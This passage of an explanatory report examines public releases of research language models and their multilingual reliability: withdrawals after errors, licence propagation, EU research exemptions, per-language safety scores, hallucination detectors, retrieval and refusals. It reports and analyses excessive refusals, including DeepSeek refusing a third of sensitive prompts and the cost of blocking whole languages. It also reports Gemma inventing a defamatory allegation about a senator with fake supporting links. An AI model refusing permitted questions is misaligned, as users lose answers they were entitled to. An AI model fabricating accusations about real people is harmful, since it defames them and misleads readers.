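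These are plain errors, and none concerns a sensitive question. The sum would be wrong in any language. The questions about eggs and goats rest on false premises, which a model with more post-training would be more likely to reject. Guy reports no answers to the same questions in English, so the episode is not evidence of a language gap. It is also little evidence of whether a more equal share of French text made Lucie's answers less centred on the English-speaking world, which was the aim of the research.

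### Gemma: a developer's tool that anyone could question

Google offers Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, to developers for use in their own products. The public could also use Gemma through AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. VentureBeat reports that visitors had to declare that they were developers, but that non-developers also used the site, which was easier for beginners than Google's other development platform.

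US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had answered a question about her with an invented allegation of serious misconduct. In her letter, quoted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio After Senator Blackburn Accuses Model* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she wrote that the links given to support the allegation led to error pages and unrelated articles. She called the answer defamation and rejected the idea that it was a harmless hallucination.

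Google announced on 31 October 2025 that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. It did not discuss her letter, but said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model," it wrote. Developers could still use Gemma through a programming interface.

The removal made it harder for casual visitors to question Gemma, but it did not correct the model. Developers could still build chatbots with Gemma, and users might then get similar false claims. Google also knew about the risk. At a recent Senate hearing, Blackburn had mentioned a lawsuit over false statements that Google's models had allegedly made about someone else, and a Google vice-president had replied that hallucinations were a known issue.

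This was a factual error on a sensitive question, but the reported exchange was in English and nobody compared it with the same exchange in another language. The dispute was about who should have access to a model that generates made-up claims about real people.

Google's account of its intentions is the most convincing of the three, because it had at least asked visitors to declare that they were developers. Academia Sinica had advertised its model for answering questions, and Linagora had promoted Lucie as an alternative to ChatGPT. But Google's intentions were little help to Blackburn, because a label that warns users does not protect other people whom the model's answers falsely accuse.

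### The argument for opening early

Liao defended the Taiwanese release as a test "in the spirit of open source software". The researcher had put out an unfinished program and asked everyone to help test it. The project's NT$300,000 budget could not have paid for thousands of testers. In one sense the public test worked, since within three days users had found a serious fault and some had correctly suspected the training data.

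Supporters also argue that speakers of less well-served languages cannot wait for a finished product. Gouvert and colleagues released Lucie's components so that others could start using them, and described them as the first steps in a larger programme. They warn that a model trained on little text in a language is also likely to contain little information about the cultures associated with that language. Lee makes a political version of the argument. According to Global Voices, he thinks Taiwan could not ban a Chinese chatbot such as Ernie Bot, but a Taiwanese one would at least give people a choice. The secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy, quoted by the Control Yuan, said that no model is perfect and asked the country to be tolerant of its researchers' work and give them a chance to respond to feedback.

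These are good reasons to involve outsiders early, but weaker reasons to skip simple checks. The Taiwanese researcher could have found the main fault alone by asking the model ten questions about Taiwan. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes testing government-sponsored models by trying to draw out mainland Chinese answers in a Taiwanese context, and says a program can check the results. Public testing is more useful for finding problems developers would not think to look for.

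Volunteers can also report only the errors they notice. Almost everyone in Taiwan knows the date of the national day, but few people would spot a false date in a biography of a Qing official, the kind of text the model was supposed to write.

A public failure can harm people who never took part in the test. The *Global Times* ran Xu's article under a headline announcing that Taiwan's "self-developed" AI showed Taiwan to be part of China. Because the model had repeated Beijing's position, a Beijing newspaper could present that position as news from Taiwan.

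Many of the benefits of openness do not require a public chat page. Researchers can download a model, inspect its training data and publish what they find. Kamińska and Klynina, for example, could compare Ukrainian and Russian adaptations of Gemma because Google had released the model's parameters. Linagora published the data others would need to investigate Lucie's mistakes. Offering downloads carries its own risk, but it is a separate decision from opening a chat page under a national academy's name.

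### Why three withdrawals don't give a failure rate

These cases became news because the answers were absurd or offensive and because they involved a national academy, a state-backed project and a senator. Journalists are less likely to hear about a small university's chatbot that gives slightly outdated vaccine advice.

Publicity also affects how many errors people find. Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong and its launch campaign attracts 50,000 questions. It will give 1,000 wrong answers, any of which could end up in a screenshot. Another model gets 30% wrong, but its few visitors ask only 200 questions, so it gives 60 wrong answers. The first model is far more accurate but much more likely to cause a scandal.

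Collections of incidents can have the same bias. The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* is an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news articles. Counting such entries would show how many failures journalists covered, but not how many research models were released without a failure.

Some releases seem to have gone better. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council also built its Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) on Llama models, but Global Voices reports that its developers carefully selected text from local government, newspapers, universities and publishers. Yang reports in *NSTC releases new AI language model* that the council released it in April 2024 for academia and industry. The Control Yuan lists later uses, including a search system for agricultural knowledge and a chatbot that speaks Taiwanese.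 Of 60 companies that received public computing power, 22 chose to train TAIDE further for their own purposes.

That is evidence of usefulness, but not of a low error rate on sensitive questions. The council's comparison with a much larger Llama model covered translation in both directions, writing articles and letters, and summarising, none of which tests whether a model correctly answers a question such as who governs Taiwan.

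Project TAME, another open model for Taiwan, had a promising start in July 2024. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that it scored higher than GPT-4o on Taiwan's bar exam and beat 89% of the human candidates. Its industrial and academic partners had supplied nearly 500 billion tokens from their specialised fields. The bar exam tests knowledge of local law but leaves out most of the history and politics that caused trouble for Academia Sinica.

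In France, CroissantLLM, a smaller model trained on equal amounts of French and English, was published with its data before Lucie appeared. Gouvert and colleagues reused some of its paired French and English texts to train Lucie. A research model can succeed in this way without being a reliable chatbot, though such successes rarely make headlines.

To estimate how often public trials go wrong, researchers would need a list of every research model released through a public chat page in a given year, including those nobody wrote about. They would then have to ask each model the same questions in the languages it was meant to serve. The study would miss any models withdrawn before it began, unless their makers had kept copies or records of the answers.

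## Do restrictions and release checks work?

Academia Sinica, Linagora and Google closed their public pages only after users had found the mistakes. Developers can also act earlier by forbidding some uses in a licence, testing each language before release, flagging probable errors, giving the model official documents, or having it answer through English or refuse. Researchers have measured what happens to licences in practice and how often finished products refuse. They have mostly tested error detectors in the laboratory, and nobody seems to have published measurements of the newest scheme for supplying official voting information in several languages.

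### Licences that rarely reach the application

Open-weight models usually come with a licence. Some licences forbid commercial use, some allow only research, and AI-specific ones forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or medical decisions. These terms protect the public only if developers who build applications with the model follow them and pass them on.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models came from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and the applications from GitHub, where programmers publish code. In chains where the dataset, model and application all had a known licence, AI-specific terms carried over from model to application only 4.2% of the time. In 77.9% of cases, the application had a permissive licence, which allows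 almost any use. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has an AI-specific licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and have a known licence lacked those terms.

A year earlier, the same team found even lower rates in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covered about 136,000 software projects. AI-specific terms carried over 0.4% of the time and non-commercial terms 6.7%. Overall, 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The later study included only models that declare their training data, so its higher figure of 4.2% does not necessarily mean that programmers have become more careful.

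Both studies compared licence labels and did not examine how people used the models. A programmer can publish an application's own code under a permissive licence while the model inside it stays under stricter terms. Even then, AI-specific licences commonly require the application to include the model's original terms, as Jewitt and colleagues point out. A missing label is therefore good evidence that the next programmer will not see the restriction, but it does not show that anyone has broken it. The 2026 study also counted chains instead of applications, so it could count an application up to 21 times if its model has 21 declared datasets.

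Most programmers probably aren't trying to evade the bans. They seem to neglect licence terms in general, including those that would not limit them at all. Even permissive licences usually require users to keep a copyright notice, which is easy to do. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 2,104 links between applications and models that had a proper notice, and found that the application preserved the notice in only 121 of them (5.75%).

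Developers also set limits in a model card, their published description of a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 of 100 model cards on Hugging Face named uses the model was unsuitable for. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found mentions of intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. A keyword search cannot show whether the advice is specific enough to be useful.

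A list of supported languages is an even weaker restriction, because a model can still answer in unlisted languages. Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The developers of one model officially listed only English, but it could also use other languages. Someone who writes to such a model in Telugu may get a fluent reply and never learn that Telugu isn't officially supported.

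### When the European research exemption ends

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 has two exemptions for research. The Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

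The second exemption ends when the developer first supplies the product in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, or first supplies it to someone for its intended use. A company that opens a chat page to everyone could hardly argue that the page is only for research, even if it labels the page that way. A university's free test page is less clear. The university might argue that it is not engaged in commerce and that visitors are helping with an experiment, but an experiment on the public looks much like testing in real-world conditions.

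Losing the exemption does not mean a chatbot has to give correct answers. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The maker of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to ensure people know they are talking to a machine, and suppliers of general-purpose models have to document them. No general rule in the Act requires a chatbot to be equally accurate in every language.

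### One score for seven languages

Before releasing a model, large developers test it and publish many of the results in a system card. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian but combined the languages in its reported results. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic adds in its app.

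If the seven languages had equal numbers of requests, every language must have scored at least 96.7% with the app's instructions, because a lower score in one would pull the average below 99.53% even if the other six scored 100%. Without the instructions, one language could have scored only 81% while the other six scored 97%. So the combined figure is fairly reassuring for users of Anthropic's app in these languages, but much less so for users of products that other companies build on the model.

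These requests concerned topics such as drugs and violence, not historical or political facts. The card also covers political even-handedness, stereotypes, elections and factual errors, but it does not state the language of those tests. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the test of stereotypes, the model correctly chose "unknown" 100% of the time. But a score in one language is a poor guide to scores in another, since Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "unknown" much more often in English than in Bangla. The card acknowledges that "Output quality varies by language", and Anthropic publishes some knowledge scores by language on a separate page.

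OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported an error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, but its section on factual errors does not break down the results by language. A test based on user reports may also miss errors in languages whose speakers have few other sources to check answers against.

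Averages can also make a language gap look smaller. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on the full set on average, and the largest drop was Gemini 2.5 Flash's, from 0.65 to 0.53. But English prompts make up a quarter of the full set. If E is the English score and A the score for all four languages, the average for the other three is

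(4A − E) ÷ 3.

For Gemini, this gives an average of (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.49 for the other three languages, so the gap between them and English is 0.16 instead of 0.12. One of the three could score below 0.49.

A separate score for each language is only as reliable as the test that produced it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 safety datasets, including where the text came from, how people had labelled it and whether others could obtain it. It found gaps that were generally worse in languages with less text. A developer's truthful statement that it evaluated a model in Hausa may therefore mislead readers into assuming that the test was as rigorous as the English one. The safety institutes' joint exercise found that safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English and that people still needed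 to check the grades given by LLM judges.

*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting evaluations, with a field for the languages tested. One sample card lists 63 languages but gives only single scores for general knowledge and mathematics, such as 77.3 on a test called MMLU-Redux. The form would make missing languages easier to spot, but a list of languages alone would not show whether a model performs worse in some of them. The form is so far only a recommendation, and there is no evidence that it changes what developers release.

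Thorough testing is expensive. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers to 82% of 150 ordinary voter questions in Spanish, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 1,420 questions per language, or nearly 60,000 for 42 languages. People who know each language and the local rules would also have to check the grading. A small laboratory could not afford that, but a company could publish separate results for the languages it has already tested at almost no cost.

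### Error detectors need examples in each language

An error detector estimates whether a model's answer is false, so that the chatbot can add a warning, look for a source or withhold the answer. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether detectors get worse in the same languages as the models do. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their best detectors were small classifiers that learned to recognise wrong answers from a model's internal numbers. Two other methods asked the model the same question several times and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of error.

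The table gives averages over the four models for questions about capitals, such as the capital of Irion County in Texas. The detector score is the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 50. Some figures are calculated from the percentage drops that Datta and colleagues report.

| Language | Correct answers | Detector trained in that language | Detector trained only in English | Detector trained in all five |
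|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| German | 64% | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 70 | 54 | 68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 71 | 56 | 71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 70 | 52 | 67 |

The models' accuracy was two-thirds lower in Urdu than in English, but a detector trained on Urdu answers to tell right from wrong scored only 10 points lower than the English detector. Datta and colleagues suggest that the detector's task is easier because it only has to choose between two labels, while a model has to produce the right words from a huge vocabulary. But a detector trained only on English answers did hardly better than guessing in Urdu, so a developer who wants to protect Urdu speakers first needs a large set of graded Urdu answers.

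The advantage was also smaller on humanities exam questions, which are closer to many sensitive questions. With a similar classifier, the detector score was 22% lower in Bengali than in English, while the models' accuracy was 36% lower.

Even a detector that works equally well in two languages does not protect their speakers equally. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong answers, wrongly flags 30% of right ones, and the chatbot withholds everything it flags. Given the accuracy figures in the table, 100 questions in each language would produce the following results.

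| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 54 | 18 |
| Wrong answers shown | 7 | 22 |
| Answers withheld | 39 | 60 |
| Share of shown answers that are wrong | 11% | 55% |

With the detector, Urdu speakers would get fewer answers, and more than half of those would still be wrong, compared with 74% without it. The detector could not fully make up for the model's poor accuracy in Urdu.

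The experiment may somewhat exaggerate the differences between languages, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference text. People who checked a sample found this rule reliable in more than 95% of English cases, compared with more than 88% of cases in other languages, where names often have several spellings. The models tested are also much weaker than today's best, and each question had one short answer.

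Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, built a more elaborate detector that examines many layers of a model. It scored up to 98.55 in English, and they report that it also beat other methods in French, Bangla and Amharic. However, they created the test in those three languages by translating English questions and their right and wrong answers. The test therefore shows whether the detector recognises translated English mistakes, not whether it catches the mistakes a model makes when writing in, for example, Amharic. Neither team tested a detector in a public chatbot.

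### Official information, if the chatbot uses it

Retrieval gives a model documents to consult while it answers, which should help most with facts that change, such as election rules. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local officials and monitors it for changes. The service covers registration, deadlines and voting locations "across languages", and the answers link to official sources.

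OpenAI does not name the languages or report how much the service improved accuracy, and no independent measurement seems to be public. The audit of voter questions by de la Fuente and colleagues took place in June, so it is only a baseline. Repeating its questions in English and Spanish, with the service on and off, would show whether the gap has narrowed. The testers would have to use the public app, because the developer interface used for OpenAI's model in June may not include the service.

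Giving a chatbot good documents would probably help somewhat. In the audit, answers that cited no source were much less likely to be complete, especially in Spanish. But a chatbot can fail even with good documents. It has to recognise a Spanish question as one about voting, pick the right state, translate the election terms correctly and include every step. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model documents about Singapore, it produced more error-free answers in both Chinese and Tamil, but the gap between the two languages grew from 8 to 23 points.

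Retrieval also requires a trustworthy source. American election officials set election deadlines, so a model can rely on what they publish about them, but a government's official account of a massacre by its own army is not enough to establish what happened.

### Answering through English

A chatbot could also translate every question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. For simple facts, the possible gain is large. The models Datta and colleagues tested answered 77% of the questions about capitals correctly in English and 26% in Urdu. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 machine-translated Urdu questions and answers about capitals, and found that 96% of the translations were correct. If translating into English and back preserved the meaning equally often, accuracy in Urdu could rise to about 74% (0.77 × 0.96). This is a rough estimate, since they did not test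 this method.

While choosing a translation program, the researchers found that some programs translated names literally. They turned Future Shop, a company, into the Hindi for "shop of the future", and *Spectre* into the word for ghosts. A similar mistake with a politician's name could produce an accurate answer about the wrong person.

Answering contested questions through English can remove the visible differences between languages while giving everyone the slant of English-language sources. It can also increase bias. With some prompts, GPT-4.1-mini relied more on Bangladeshi stereotypes in English than in Bangla, so answering Bangla questions through English might make its answers more prejudiced. It also would not help with a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose English answers about China were already very favourable to the government. Translation works best for questions with a settled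 answer that English sources cover well. Developers would need to check other answers against sources in several languages.

### What refusal prevents and what it withholds

A refusal makes no factual error and takes no side, but it leaves the user without an answer. In *Cross-National Audit*, part of the replication of the press-freedom study, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about 1,700 of roughly 5,000 politically sensitive prompts (33.6%), and GPT-5.5 refused about 125 (2.5%). The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical Chinese and English phrases, so these figures may leave out refusals that were worded differently.

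When DeepSeek did answer questions about China, its answers were the most favourable of any model's, so its refusals did not leave only neutral answers. GPT-5.5 seldom refused and was the most accurate model in the voter audit. The questions were different, but a model can evidently be reliable without refusing often.

Developers also test for unnecessary refusals. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmless questions on sensitive subjects in the same seven languages as the harmful ones. The model refused none of them on its own and 0.34% when given the app's instructions. This figure is also an average across languages. If the seven languages were equally represented and all the refusals were in one of them, the refusal rate in that language would be 2.4%.

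Some refusals come from a separate filter that checks messages against a written policy. A poor filter can let dangerous answers through, block harmless questions, or both. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested such filters for African languages and found that every family of models scored highest in English. Two filters scored above 97 out of 100 in English on a measure that combines how many violations a filter catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The study calls English tests a "deceptive ceiling" because these scores did not carry over to low-resource languages.

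### Who pays for caution

Suppose a developer's chatbot answers 95% of health questions correctly in English but only 75% in Wolof, so the developer switches off Wolof. For every 100 questions, Wolof speakers avoid 25 wrong answers but lose 75 right ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' grading rule, switching off Wolof is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true for questions about the dose of a heart drug but not for questions about a clinic's opening hours, so blocking particular kinds of question would usually harm users less than blocking the whole language.

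The calculation also depends on what people do instead. Those who also read French can ask again in French. Others may consult a nurse, search the web or use an unfiltered copy of an open-weight model that makes more mistakes. In all of these cases, the developer avoids embarrassment and records fewer errors, even if some users are now worse informed.

Releasing a chatbot without these checks saves the developer the price of testing but leaves users and the people the chatbot describes to bear the risk. A developer could reduce both the expense and the risk by first opening an untested language to a small group of speakers, paying them to check the chatbot's answers, and publishing the error rate. Speakers of the language would then know how far to trust the chatbot, and the developer would have graded examples for training an error detector in that language.
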